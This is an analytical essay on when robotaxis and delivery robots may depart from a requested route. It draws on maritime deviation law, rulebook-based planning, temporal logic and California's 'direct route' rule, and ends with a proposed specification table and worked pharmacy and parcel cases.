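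Disclosure arguably makes all of this unnecessary, because a rider who knows that the shop pays can decide for themselves, as adults do with coupons and loyalty points. If the rival offers to cover an $18 fare in return for six minutes of their time, many people would gladly accept, and refusing to pass on the offer would be paternalistic. A stop that the requester accepts on those terms isn't a commercial detour, because it isn't at their expense.

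The e-book experiment suggests that a label alone won't ensure that kind of informed choice, at least when the assistant is also trying to persuade. The agent should describe the rival neutrally and show it next to the best unpaid pharmacy, with the difference in minutes. Silence should never count as agreement to a paid stop, because an operator that earns $5 from a wrong guess has a reason to overestimate how sure it is about what the rider wants.

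The flooded road makes a bad motive easier to hide. Suppose the car has to leave its usual road, and of the two dry roads left, it takes the one that passes the rival and is three minutes longer. The flood justifies leaving the usual road but not the extra three minutes. The message "Rerouting because of flooding" would be true, but it would conceal why the car chose the longer road.

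## How has the law decided when a carrier may leave the agreed route?

A merchant who sends cargo by sea names a port and then loses control of the trip. If the captain goes somewhere else first, the merchant may find out only when the goods arrive late or rotten. Courts developed the *doctrine of deviation* for such cases, which raise much the same question as robotaxis do now. *Deviation in Contracts of Sea Carriage* (Hubbard, 1986) traces the doctrine to a 1614 compilation of the laws of the Hanse towns, under which a captain who sailed to another port without cause had to pay for any loss.

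The doctrine applies to ships and would not automatically bind a robotaxi company. But over its long history, courts have applied it to hard cases and carriers have looked for ways around it.

### The agreed route and the usual route

The *carrier* is the company that transports the goods. It issues a *bill of lading*, a document that records the goods and their destination and can pass from the seller to a buyer. If the contract specifies a route, that is the agreed route. Most bills name only the ports, and the ship must then take the usual route between them.

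i-law's handbook chapter *Deviation and Delay* says that courts presume the usual route is the direct one unless someone proves otherwise, but that it often differs for navigational or commercial reasons. A ship from Auckland to London could go through the Suez or Panama Canal or around either of two capes, and the best choice depends on the season and on any wars along the way. Tetley, in *Selected Problems of Maritime Law under the Hague Rules*, identifies the real route from the line's past practice, its advertisements, the booking note and the bill of lading. In *Frenkel v MacAndrews* (1929), a carrier regularly sailed either direct or by way of Levante, and people knew that this ship was taking the longer way. The court held that the longer way was the contract route, so there was no deviation.

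This would suit a robotaxi that habitually takes quiet streets, but it could also let an operator's own habits define what is usual. If the only robotaxi company in a city always took the long way to the airport, that would become the usual route, and nobody could complain of a detour. The reference route avoids this problem because it depends on which roads were available rather than on the company's habits.

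Taxi rules like those in New York City and Topeka use the short route as the baseline instead, so a driver can't defend a detour by showing that it was customary. Taken literally, though, Topeka's "shortest convenient route" gives a driver little freedom to avoid a flooded street while the passenger is asleep, although the word "convenient" might allow it.

In sea law, a deviation must also be intentional, so a navigational error does not count as one. i-law gives the example of a captain with indigestion who set the wrong course out of Glasgow and ran the ship ashore. It is hard to say whether Darren Findling's trip into the garage was a deviation or an error, because Waymo's software deliberately routed the car there, but only because it had wrongly calculated that this was quickest. The distinction matters more for blame than for what the operator should do next, since a passenger in the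 wrong place needs help either way.

### Reasonable for whom?

Many countries apply the Hague-Visby Rules, a 1924 international code for sea carriage that was revised in 1968. The UK's *Carriage of Goods by Sea Act 1971* sets them out. Under Article IV rule 4, a carrier does not breach the contract by deviating "in saving or attempting to save life or property at sea", or by "any reasonable deviation", and is not liable for any resulting loss.

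The Rules don't define "reasonable". In practice, a ship may go around a storm or put a sick person ashore. The Swedish Club's *Section 8 Deviation*, guidance from a ship insurer, adds searching for someone lost overboard, saving the ship and its cargo, and avoiding a port closed by a strike or an earthquake.

A carrier has a weaker excuse for deviating if it already knew about the danger when it agreed to the trip. Tetley describes an American case in which a ship unloaded its cargo in Puerto Rico instead of Havana. The court held this unreasonable, noting that the political situation in Cuba was well known when the carrier signed the bills of lading. Waymo was in a similar position to that carrier if it had already planned to restrict the area around Sam Schwartz's hotel when it accepted his booking.

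In *Scaramanga v Stamp* (1880), the court distinguished between deviating to save lives and deviating to save property. A steamer carrying wheat met a ship in distress. The steamer could have taken the crew off safely, but its master agreed to tow the ship into port for £1,000, and the steamer ran aground on the way, losing the wheat. Chief Justice Cockburn called the desire to save life "one of the most beneficial instincts of humanity" and did not want the law to discourage it. But the court held the steamer's owner liable because the tow went beyond what the crew's safety required and put someone else's wheat at risk to earn the owner a fee.

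Hill Dickinson's *Deviation to save lives* (2014) explains that the older common law excuses deviations to save lives, while the Hague-Visby Rules also excuse deviations to save property. The common-law rule seems better for vehicles with passengers. A robotaxi has a good reason to delay its rider to help an injured cyclist, but not to help another of the company's cars out of a ditch.

*Stag Line v Foscolo Mango*, usually cited as a 1932 case, concerns when a deviation is reasonable and for whom. In 1929 the steamship *Ixia* left Swansea with coal for Constantinople. Two engineers were on board to test a fuel-saving device and were supposed to leave with the pilot. But the ship's firemen had been drinking heavily before they joined and didn't raise enough steam for the test in time, so the ship turned about five miles off its course to land the engineers at St Ives. It then kept too close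 to the Cornish coast instead of going straight back to its route, and hit a rock. Nobody died, but the ship and the coal were a total loss.

In *Stag Line Ltd v Foscolo, Mango & Company Ltd* (1931), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the shipowner. Lord Buckmaster admitted that he found the question difficult, but said that a court must consider every circumstance and that a deviation must be reasonable to both contracting parties "and not merely to one".

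Judges have disagreed about how widely this applies. Tetley reads the case as decided on the fact that only the shipowner benefited. In the court below, however, Lord Justice Greer had said that a deviation could be allowed even if it served only the ship's interests, as long as no reasonable cargo owner would object. Tetley thinks neither test works in every case and suggests asking whether the deviation fits the best interests and practices of commerce.

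Greer's test is probably the most useful for passengers. Few would object to a turn that adds ten seconds to their trip and saves the operator a call to a remote assistant, even though they gain nothing from it. Tetley's version would be risky in a new industry, where companies are still deciding its practices.

The carrier won in *Toronto Elevators Limited v Colonial Steamships Limited* (1950), decided by the Exchequer Court of Canada. The *Laketon* was bringing grain to an elevator at Sarnia, Ontario. Because of the current, it had to pass the elevator, turn two miles downstream and come back. On the way back it stopped for fuel, struck the fuel dock and tore a hole in its side, which let water into the grain. It had enough fuel to reach the elevator, but perhaps not enough to move around the harbour if it had to wait to unload. The court held that the stop was reasonable. Unlike St Ives,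 the dock was on the ship's way, and the fuel was for the voyage itself.

Whether a detour for fuel is justified can depend on the reason for it. The Swedish Club warns that going off route only because fuel is cheap at another port may well be unjustified, since only the carrier benefits. A robotaxi about to run out of charge is in the *Laketon*'s position, but one that crosses town with a passenger on board to get cheaper electricity is not. United States law is stricter about deviations to load or unload cargo or passengers, which its version of rule 4 presumes unreasonable unless the carrier proves otherwise. A similar presumption would suit detours that earn an operator money, because the operator knows why the car left the route and the rider usually doesn't.

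### Terms that let the carrier go anywhere

Carriers tried to avoid these disputes by writing *liberty clauses* into their contracts, which give the ship permission to leave its route. The best-known example comes from *Glynn v Margetson & Company*, which the House of Lords decided in 1893. A merchant shipped oranges from Malaga to Liverpool. The printed form let the ship call at any port in any order in the Mediterranean, the Black Sea and several other regions, "for any other purpose whatsoever". The ship first went about 350 miles in the opposite direction, to Burriana on Spain's east coast, to pick up more cargo. By the time it reached Liverpool, the oranges had spoiled.

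The House of Lords held that a printed clause could not defeat the main object of the contract, which was to carry oranges from Malaga to Liverpool. It limited the clause to ports in the course of that voyage and upheld an award of £589. The shipowner had a respectable argument, since the words plainly covered Burriana, the clause was common in the trade, and the freedom to collect other cargo kept prices down for everyone. Its lawyers also said that the lower courts had written a new contract for the parties.

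Liberty clauses can still protect a carrier after this decision. Tetley cites a 1934 case about a cargo of lemons in which a similar clause did so. The detour added three days to a voyage of 22 days, but it didn't frustrate the purpose of the voyage, and nobody proved that it had caused measurable harm. Clauses that name a particular event are safer for the carrier. In *Renton v Palmyra* (1956), the bill of lading let the carrier unload at another port if there was a strike. Strikes had closed London and Hull, so the ship unloaded in Hamburg, and the court upheld the clause as another way of performing the contract.

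Robotaxi companies write their own terms too. If a court reasoned as in *Glynn*, a term letting the car end a trip "at any location" would excuse a stop around the corner but not one on the far side of the city. The court would be much more likely to uphold a term saying that the car will stop at the nearest open street if police close the road, because riders can tell what they are agreeing to. Tetley objects to general clauses for a similar reason, which is that the customer cannot know the route when the goods are shipped.

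In *Leduc v Ward* (1888), the Court of Appeal held that a shipowner could not defend a detour on the ground that the people who shipped the cargo had known about it. The ship was carrying rapeseed from Fiume (now Rijeka, Croatia) to Dunkirk, under a bill of lading that allowed it to call at any ports in any order. It headed for Glasgow and sank in a storm off the mouth of the Clyde. The claim came from a later holder of the bill, who was entitled to rely on its terms, which gave Dunkirk as the destination. Lord Esher, one of the judges, remarked that "business could not be carried on" if the liberty to call at any ports allowed a trip like that.

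This makes sense for parcels. If a sender privately agrees that a robot may leave a package at a depot 10 miles away, but the recipient's tracking page still shows their own address, the private agreement shouldn't count against the recipient. The same reasoning helps with rides that someone else booked, because a parent's or an employer's knowledge that the car will make an extra stop is not the same as the passenger's consent.

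### Losing the protection of the contract

Carriers work hard to avoid a finding of deviation because the penalty is severe. The Hague-Visby Rules normally protect a carrier from liability for losses from many causes, including storms, fires it didn't cause, and even its crew's mistakes in navigation. They also cap what it must pay and bar claims after a year. A carrier that deviates without justification can lose these protections, in some cases even for losses that the deviation did not cause.

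In *Davis v Garrett* (1830), a barge carrying lime from the Medway to the Regent's Canal called at two places in the opposite direction. A storm caught it, the lime got wet and the barge burned. The carrier argued that a storm could also have struck on the proper route. The court rejected this argument because a wrongdoer couldn't rely on the mere possibility of the same loss. It left open whether he could escape liability by proving that the loss was bound to happen anyway.

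In *Thorley v Orchis* (1907), a ship sailing from Limassol to London made two extra calls in Asia Minor. It arrived safely, but the goods were damaged during unloading. The detour did not cause the damage, and the bill of lading would normally have excused the carrier. The court held that the carrier had lost that excuse when it left the route. The carrier could still use the few defences open to any carrier without a special contract, such as damage due to the nature of the goods.

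In *Hain v Tate & Lyle* (1936), Lord Atkin said the cargo owner may treat the contract as over, "however slight the deviation", or keep it in force. He suggested the reason might be insurance. Under the *Marine Insurance Act 1906, Section 46* (1906), an unexcused deviation releases the insurer from that moment, even if the ship returns to its route before any loss. A detour could therefore leave the cargo owner uninsured, so it seemed fair for the carrier to bear the risk.

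Many lawyers now find this too harsh. In 1980 the House of Lords decided that, in contracts generally, whether a protective clause survives a serious breach depends on the contract's wording. Hubbard notes that Lord Wilberforce took care to preserve the deviation cases, suggesting they be treated as a special group with historical and commercial roots. The High Court of Justice considered those cases in *Dera Commercial Estate v Derya Inc* (2018). LexBlog's *Dera Commercial Estate v. Derya Inc* (2018) recounts that Jordan's customs authorities refused a cargo of maize because of damage and "apparent fungus". A local court then allowed fumigation on board, but the ship sailed to Turkey, where the maize was sold. The judge held that the carrier could not rely on the one-year limit for claims. i-law's *Deviation* says that she would have preferred to bring deviation into line with ordinary contract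 law but felt obliged to follow *Hain*.

A rule like this has some appeal for commercial detours. Suppose a robotaxi's terms cap the company's liability, and another driver hits the car while it is taking a passenger past a shop that pays the company. Under the rule, the passenger would not have to prove that the detour caused the crash, and the company would have a strong reason to stay on its route.

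The rule is too harsh on honest misjudgements. The ship in *Hain* went off course because a telegraph breakdown kept its orders from reaching the captain. The penalty also does little about the most common harm, a small loss of time or money. Removing a liability cap doesn't help someone whose whole claim is $2, like the average airport passenger in the New York taxi study. Hubbard adds that the rule's severity encouraged carriers to write broad liberty clauses. Robotaxi companies would probably respond the same way.

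### A closed list of excuses

In insurance law, the *Marine Insurance Act 1906, Section 49* (1906) lists seven circumstances that excuse a deviation or delay, rather than relying on the open-ended word "reasonable". The road examples here are illustrations and are not part of the law.

| Excuse in section 49 | A similar case on the road |
|---|---|
| A special term in the policy allows it | The rider chose a shared ride with detours |
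| Circumstances beyond the control of the captain and the captain's employer | Police close the street |
| Reasonably necessary to comply with a warranty (a promise in the policy) | The insurer requires the car to stop if a sensor fails |
| Reasonably necessary for the safety of the ship or the insured property | The usual road floods |
| Saving human life, or helping a ship in distress where life may be in danger | The car stops for an injured cyclist |
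| Reasonably necessary to get medical help for someone on board | A passenger collapses |
| Barratry (wrongdoing by the captain or crew against the owner), if the policy covers it | An employee misuses remote access to the car |

A closed list makes it easier to know in advance what is allowed. A carrier can't justify landing two engineers at St Ives as good for business, because business isn't on the list. Saving property without any danger to life isn't on it either, unless the property is the ship itself or what the policy insures. But a closed list may exclude a sensible deviation. The *Laketon*'s fuel stop would have to count as a safety measure, which is hard to argue for a ship that had enough fuel to reach its berth.

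The list also leaves room for judgement, since three of the seven excuses depend on what is "reasonably necessary". It limits the reasons a captain may give, but someone still has to decide whether a storm was bad enough to justify leaving the route. California's definition of a direct route for heavy driverless trucks similarly allows detours and stops only for a few named reasons.

Section 49 also requires the ship to resume its course with reasonable dispatch once the excuse ends. Under a similar rule, the car avoiding the flood on its way to the pharmacy would have to return to the best road as soon as it was past the water.

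### Where ships and robotaxis differ

The comparison is closest for deliveries, since a hot meal spoils like the oranges from Malaga and the person waiting for it can't see why the robot turned. Tetley notes that courts usually make the carrier prove what the agreed route was and why leaving it was reasonable, because the carrier has all the facts. The same should apply to an operator that holds the only record of a trip. In another case Tetley cites, the court said the decision to divert should depend on all the cargo on board, not on any one shipment, which is relevant to a van with 80 parcels.

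The biggest difference with passengers is that the operator can ask them before deviating. The captain of the *Ixia* had no practical way to consult the owners of the coal, so the court had to decide afterwards what would have been reasonable for them. A robotaxi passenger can usually answer in a few seconds, so an operator that could have asked and didn't should find it harder to justify its deviation as reasonable. Parcels fall in between because replies take longer.

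The other difference is that a detour takes away some of a passenger's liberty as well as their time. Money can put a merchant in nearly the same position as if the oranges had arrived fresh, but it can't do the same for someone who spent 20 minutes unable to get out of a car going the wrong way. Sea law has no equivalent of the "Pull over" button because cargo doesn't need to get out, so it offers no guidance on when a passenger must be able to.

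## How could permissible deviation be written into an agent's instructions?

A court can decide after a voyage whether a detour was reasonable, but a robotaxi at a flooded junction has to decide before it turns, so its operator needs to write the rule in advance. The rule could be a closed list of reasons, an open standard of reasonableness, a limit on the detour ratio (the distance or time travelled divided by that of the reference route), or a ranking in which a more important rule always overrides a less important one.

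### Lists, standards and limits

A closed list might let a car leave its route only for a flood, a fire, a crash or a police closure. Riders can read the list before they book, and an inspector can compare it with what the car did. But if the list omits a good reason to deviate, such as a fallen tree, the car has no permission to go around the block. The operator can add fallen trees to the list, but Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that listing every combination of rules that might conflict is cumbersome and often intractable.

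Some researchers instead add exceptions in layers. The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a system by Manas and Paschke in which the base rule forbids crossing a solid line and an exception allows a car to cross it with caution to pass a stalled vehicle. The exception specifies both a reason and a permitted response. If the instructions listed only reasons, such as a flood, a car could take almost any other road whenever one applied.

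An open standard tells the agent to deviate only when reasonable, which covers cases nobody thought of, such as a fallen tree. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, partly about a car taking a commuter to an important meeting. The car catches up with a slow cyclist where double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the law. The resulting framework permits "constrained deviations when appropriately justified".

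An instruction to act "appropriately" is sensible advice for a human driver, but for an agent, a programmer who works for the operator has to decide what the word means. An open-ended standard like this typically fails because nobody outside the company knows what it permits until there is a dispute.

A limit on the detour ratio is much easier to check. If the limit is 1.2 and the reference route takes 20 minutes, the car may take up to 24. But the limit doesn't take into account why the car deviates. It permits a four-minute detour past a sponsor on every such trip, but forbids a six-minute detour around a flood that the car discovers on the way. (If the operator knew about the flood at the start, the reference route already avoids it.) A fixed ratio is also too strict for a two-minute trip, where one closed street puts the car over the limit, and too generous for a 50-minute trip to the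 airport, where it gives the operator ten spare minutes. A car that drops its passenger 200 metres early can also have a ratio below 1, and so score better than one that reaches the door.

### Ranking the rules

The best-known ranking method for self-driving cars is the *rulebook*. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed it at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rule is a function *r* that gives each possible outcome *x* a number, *r*(*x*), for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. For a speed limit, the number might be the seconds spent above it.

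The rulebook then puts the rules in order of priority. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if

for every rule *r* with *r*(*y*) < *r*(*x*), there is a higher-priority rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*).

In other words, wherever *y* does better on one rule, *x* has to do better on a more important one. If every rule has its own place in the order, the car compares outcomes on the top rule first and moves to the next only if they tie, as in alphabetical order.

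Suppose the car has three ways to reach the pharmacy the rider named. All the figures are invented.

| Route | Collision risk: serious crashes per million trips | Legality: seconds spent breaking traffic law | Fidelity to the request: minutes late | Comfort: jolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual road, flooded | 400 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bridge road | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Bus lane, closed to cars | 2 | 40 | 1 | 0 |

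With the rules ranked in the order of the columns, the car first rules out the flooded road because it has the highest collision risk. The other two routes tie on collision risk, so the car takes the bridge road, which does better on legality. If fidelity ranked above legality, the car would take the bus lane to save three minutes. Comfort doesn't affect either result.

A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked. If legality and fidelity are unranked, neither the bridge road nor the bus lane counts as better, and the manufacturer may choose between them. Censi and colleagues treat this freedom as an advantage because regulators can set the priorities that matter and leave the rest open. In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, Slutsky suggests that the law could set some base priorities and companies could add others consistent with them. However, the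 order of legality and fidelity matters to passengers.

Engineers more often multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, another of the rulebook's developers, objects in the same article that this lets efficiency compensate for danger, and that a single total makes it hard to see why the robot chose as it did. Absolute limits give no guidance when every option breaks one, whereas a rulebook still identifies the least bad outcome.

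Rankings used to be slow to compute because the usual method solves a separate problem for each rule. Halder and colleagues round each score to a limited number of steps and pack the results into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. In decimal form, with lawbreaking counted in tens of seconds and risk capped at 9, the number might be 9001 for the flooded road, 2042 for the bridge road and 2410 for the bus lane. The car takes the bridge road because it has the smallest number.

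### When a tiny difference wins

A strict ranking of rules typically fails when it accepts a large loss on a lower rule for a trivial gain on a higher one. Suppose a better estimate lowers the bus lane's crash rate from 2 per million trips to 1.9. Under a strict ranking, the car would now take the bus lane, breaking the law for 40 seconds to prevent one crash in ten million trips.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by giving each rule a threshold *γ* and counting only the risk above it:

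*r*<sub>risk</sub>(*x*) = max(*ρ*(*x*) − *γ*, 0)

Here *ρ*(*x*) is the estimated risk of breaking the rule. If *γ* is 5 crashes per million, the bridge road and the bus lane both score zero, so the agent again chooses between them by legality. It still rejects the flooded road, which scores 395.

Ignoring any difference in risk smaller than, say, 1 crash per million can make the ranking of routes circular. Suppose three routes have risks of 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6 crashes per million and take 20, 15 and 10 minutes. The 10-minute route ranks above the 15-minute one because their risks count as equal and it is faster. The 15-minute route ranks above the 20-minute one for the same reason. But the 20-minute route ranks above the 10-minute one because it is safer by more than 1 crash per million, so no route is best. Wongpiromsarn proves that fixed thresholds never cause this problem.

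A threshold also creates a danger, because small risks add up across a fleet. At a million trips a month, a threshold of 5 serious crashes per million trips could let the software ignore five crashes a month. The 5 is only an illustration, and a regulator should probably set the real figure far lower.

Which manoeuvre counts as safer also depends on whether the measure is average or worst-case harm. In one of Wongpiromsarn's examples, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If it keeps its speed, the chance that someone steps into the road is 0.1%. If it brakes gently, the chance rises to 1%, because some pedestrians think it is giving way, but any impact is slower. Harm is scored as the square of the speed at impact. Average harm is 0.225 if the car keeps its speed and 1.75 if it brakes gently, so keeping speed looks safer. Worst-case harm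 is 225 and 175 respectively, so braking looks safer. An operator that could pick the measure for each trip could often find one that favoured the manoeuvre it wanted.

How faithful a trip is to the rider's request depends partly on how violations are combined. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) note in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark with 19 formal driving objectives, that scoring a trip by its worst violation can favour a different path from scoring it by the sum of violations. Suppose a rider with three stops could be six minutes late at one of them or three minutes late at each. The worst-case score favours the second plan, and the sum favours the first. Neither score reflects that the rider may care only about one stop, such as the one where a child is waiting.

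### Where the request fits

Most of these rules concern a few seconds of driving, and the request gets little attention. Censi and colleagues wrote that nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules, and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". Their example for an autonomous taxi ranks progress towards the goal lowest, alongside comfort. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules, with path tracking at the lowest level. It measures path tracking against an expert driver's recorded path, not a passenger's request.

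The order can vary. In a test in *Lexicographic Descent* (2024), arriving ranks above keeping to a lane, so a car stuck behind a traffic jam passes it by moving into the free lane. The paper belongs to a line of work called minimum-violation planning. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) studied cars that can't reach their goal without temporarily breaking a rule.

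Vasile, Tumova and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum-violation scLTL motion planning for mobility-on-demand*, include the rider's request in the planning problem by writing it in *temporal logic*, a formal language for what must happen and in what order. With F for "eventually" and ∨ for "or", a trip to pharmacy A is F(A), and a trip to any of three pharmacies is F(A ∨ B ∨ C). The rider also sets a deadline and can add rules, such as no speeding in residential areas. The planner then looks for the best compromise between arriving late and breaking road rules.

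That compromise is risky if it lets a car break traffic law to save a few minutes, but the notation is useful. A related paper, *Optimal On the fly Route Planning with Rich Transportation Requests*, gives the example of a customer who wants "any shopping center within Midtown". A rider who could ask for "any open pharmacy within ten minutes" would leave much less to guesswork, and going to the third pharmacy would not be a deviation. The same paper allows priorities based on a customer's membership level, so a formal specification can also include a commercial preference.

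Temporal logic can express a duty to return as well. Halder and colleagues compare five ways past a broken-down vehicle. The best one goes back to its lane afterwards, although another makes more progress without ever returning. For the flood, an operator could write

G(past the flood → F<sub>≤ 2 min</sub> back on the best road)

where G means "at all times" and the two minutes are illustrative. This is close to the duty in marine insurance law to resume course once the excuse has ended.

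Fidelity to a request also has to include reaching the destination. In the VehicleArena simulation by Yang and colleagues, MIMO-V2.6-Pro scored highest on passengers' requests, at 90.0, when it was the only model driving, but it reached the destination in 40% of those tasks. The simulation fixes the criteria for fulfilling a request when it accepts the request, and this is worth copying. An operator that did this at booking couldn't decide afterwards that stopping around the corner had been good enough.

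### California's "direct route"

The California DMV defines a "direct route" as the most efficient path between two sites, with detours and stops only for regulatory compliance, safety or vehicle servicing. The route must also be "generally linear or geographically logical".

The definition applies only to driverless vehicles with a weight rating of at least 10,001 pounds that mainly carry property. It does not cover robotaxis or pavement robots. The covered vehicles may use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only as part of a direct route between non-residential facilities such as depots, distribution centres and charging stations. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that the new regulations do not change the separate Public Utilities Commission requirements for robotaxi companies.

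Several features of this provision would suit other vehicles. It measures a trip against the available roads rather than the company's habits, and it lists the acceptable reasons, which don't include a customer paying for visits. A related provision forbids staff to choose an alternate route using only a consumer map such as Google Maps, which doesn't show where large trucks may legally go.

The definition's wording is ambiguous. The most efficient route could be the fastest, the shortest or the one that uses the least fuel, and a ring road can be faster even though it isn't linear. Servicing might include a trip across town to a cheaper charger. The definition also sets no threshold for "safety" and doesn't specify who decides or what they must record.

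The local-road rule also has a different aim, which the California DMV describes as keeping heavy vehicles from making unnecessary detours through residential neighbourhoods, school zones and urban cores. A truck that wasted an hour on freeways would apparently not break the rule, even if the delay annoyed its customer. The department had proposed that manufacturers submit all their specific routes, but dropped this after they objected that it would be a burden as they grew. Inspectors therefore have no filed route to compare with the one a truck took.

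### A specification

The proposal in the table below combines the four methods. Its list of reasons is closed, but each entry is a broad kind of reason rather than a particular event. The numerical limits, which are all illustrative, determine when the agent has to ask.

| Reason | Who may invoke it | Deviation allowed | Evidence needed | What the requester is told, and when | Consent | How to undo it |
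|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road | Software or remote assistant | Another route; a nearby drop-off point if the last street is blocked | Sensors show the obstruction, or a current closure notice | Reason and new arrival time, at booking or before the turn | Needed for over 5 extra minutes or a new drop-off point | Return to the best road; offer the original drop-off point if it reopens |
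| Danger to the passenger | Software, remote assistant or passenger | Another route, a stop or a refusal; a new destination only in a medical emergency | A named hazard; for a new destination, two independent signs and a dispatcher's advice | The hazard, at once | Not needed to avoid immediate danger; needed for a new destination if the passenger can answer | Resume when the hazard ends; keep the original address |
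| Danger to others | Software or remote assistant | Another route, a stop or a refusal | Specific people at risk | The hazard, at once | Not needed, and the passenger can't waive it | Resume by a safe road or arrange another ride |
| Official order | An authorised official | Only what the order requires | A verified message or recognised signals at the scene | That an official changed the trip, at once unless this would endanger someone | Not needed | Resume or arrange another ride when the order ends |
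| Inferred mistake | Software or support staff | A proposal only | A specific fact, such as closing hours | The fact and the choices, before departure if possible | Always needed; silence keeps the stated destination | One tap restores the original address, free of charge |
| Operator convenience | Operator | A route up to 1 minute slower than the fastest | A reason recorded before the trip | Included in the arrival time at booking | Needed for anything more | The requester can choose the fastest route |
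| Payment by a third party | Nobody; the operator may make an offer | None without acceptance | The payment and the best unpaid alternative | Both, with the difference in minutes, before choosing | Explicit, every time | Cancel, and the operator bears any extra fare |

A reason justifies only the smallest deviation that deals with it, and any extra minutes need their own reason. If the requester isn't in the vehicle, the agent sends the passenger the same message it sends the requester. For goods, the agent needs consent from the sender or the recipient, whichever controls the delivery at the time.

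When reasons conflict, preventing serious harm to people comes first. Official orders and traffic law come next, followed by the stated destination, the expected time and route, and comfort. The agent therefore shouldn't drive into someone on a crossing, even if an officer waves it on.

The ranking should not include payments, even as the lowest rule. Censi and colleagues show that adding a rule below all the others preserves every existing preference, but the new rule would still break every tie, and thresholds create many ties. If the software treated any delay under five minutes as zero, a payment could determine the route on most trips.

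### The pharmacy again

At 21:40 the rider asks to go to the pharmacy that closed at 21:30. The listed hours suggest a mistake, so before setting off the car tells the rider the hours and asks whether to go there anyway or to a pharmacy that is open. It can offer the third pharmacy, which saves 20 minutes compared with driving to the closed one first, and the rival, which saves 14 minutes, but it must mention the payment when it lists the rival. If the rider picks either one, the car is following a new instruction, not deviating.

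Suppose the rider still wants to go to the closed pharmacy because a friend is waiting outside. The car keeps that destination but has to deal with the flood. Its reason for changing the route is a blocked road if a barrier closes the usual one, or danger to the passenger if there is only water. One dry road adds four minutes, and another, which passes the rival, adds seven, so the car takes the first and tells the rider why. If the car knew about the flood at booking, it should have included the delay in the first arrival time it gave.

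If the rider doesn't answer the question about closing time, the car also goes to the stated destination. This wastes a trip whenever the guess was right, but the earlier obey, act or ask calculation showed why silence is a poor reason to change the address when the operator isn't sure of its estimates.

If every road to the pharmacy is flooded, the car may refuse or wait, but it may not choose another pharmacy by itself. After ten minutes (again an illustrative figure), it should pass the case to a remote assistant to avoid a safety trap, in which it keeps preventing harm but never gets anywhere. The assistant can offer another pharmacy, a ride home or a later trip.

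### A silent rider and an impossible address

Suppose the rider stops responding on the way. Silence is one sign, and changing the destination requires two, so the car continues to the pharmacy while staff try to wake the rider and check the cabin camera. If the rider doesn't seem to be breathing, that is the second sign, so staff call the emergency services and the dispatcher decides whether to divert the car to a hospital.

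If the rider is only asleep, the car ends up outside a closed shop, even though the operator may well have the rider's home address on file. Most riders would probably rather wake up at home, but the table doesn't allow the car to take them there without asking. This rule will sometimes waste half an hour, but it also prevents the car from delivering someone to a home they have just left after a violent argument.

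The third case is an unattended parcel. A robot has to take it to 48 Mill Lane, but the houses stop at 46. Both the map and the robot's camera show this, which is good evidence that the address is wrong but doesn't establish the right one. The sender may have meant 18 Mill Lane or 48 Mill Road. The robot can suggest both to whoever controls the delivery, but it can't leave the parcel at either one on a guess. It can't leave it at number 46 either, unless the recipient has already agreed to deliveries there.

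The robot can't follow its usual default of keeping to the requested destination if that destination doesn't exist, so the specification needs one more rule. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the robot returns the goods to the depot and the operator offers another delivery. The ten-minute limit is illustrative and would suit a book. For insulin, staff should start phoning immediately, and the parcel should stay nearby while they do.

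### "Safety" as an excuse for everything

An operator can present almost any detour as a safety measure. It could avoid a junction that needs many calls to remote assistants and justify this by calling the junction "complex". It could also stop at a sponsor's forecourt because that may be slightly safer than the kerb outside the shop the rider chose. Chang and colleagues mention a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they treat as putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. If the puddle might hide a deep hole, the same swerve becomes a safety manoeuvre. Because safety ranks above every other priority, an operator can override the rest by calling a detour a safety measure.

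The table makes this harder. The operator has to name a hazard, so "for your safety" isn't enough. The response has to be the smallest one that works, so a dangerous kerb justifies stopping a few metres further on, but not at a sponsor's shop. Danger to others never justifies a new destination. The rider hears the reason while there is still time to dispute it.

Thresholds and risk measures also need to be the same for every trip, whether or not somebody pays. Censi and colleagues argue that rules and priorities about safety and liability should come from public regulation after informed debate, not from engineers. The thresholds should also come from regulation, because an operator that can't change the ranking could get much the same effect by lowering *γ* until every small hazard counted.

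An operator could still lie about what its sensors detected, but it would have to tell a specific lie, which is easier to disprove than a vague claim about safety.

### Situations nobody foresaw

Critics of fixed rules can argue that the table will fail as soon as something happens that its writers could not have listed, such as a farmers market that is half set up or a power cut that puts out a city's traffic lights. A good taxi driver handles both with common sense, while a car searching the table for the right row may do something absurd or nothing at all. On this view, an operator would do better to give a capable language model the aim of serving the rider and let it decide how.

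The table lists kinds of reason, not events, so toxic smoke from a factory fire counts as a danger to the passenger even though no row mentions smoke. If something fits no row, the agent may still take steps that are easy to reverse, such as slowing down, asking the rider or calling a remote assistant, but it may not take the rider somewhere else. A language model could help recognise the smoke and explain the choices, but it would have no more authority to change the address than any other software. Broad permission to deviate has a poor record in any case, as the shipowner's clause in *Glynn v Margetson* showed.

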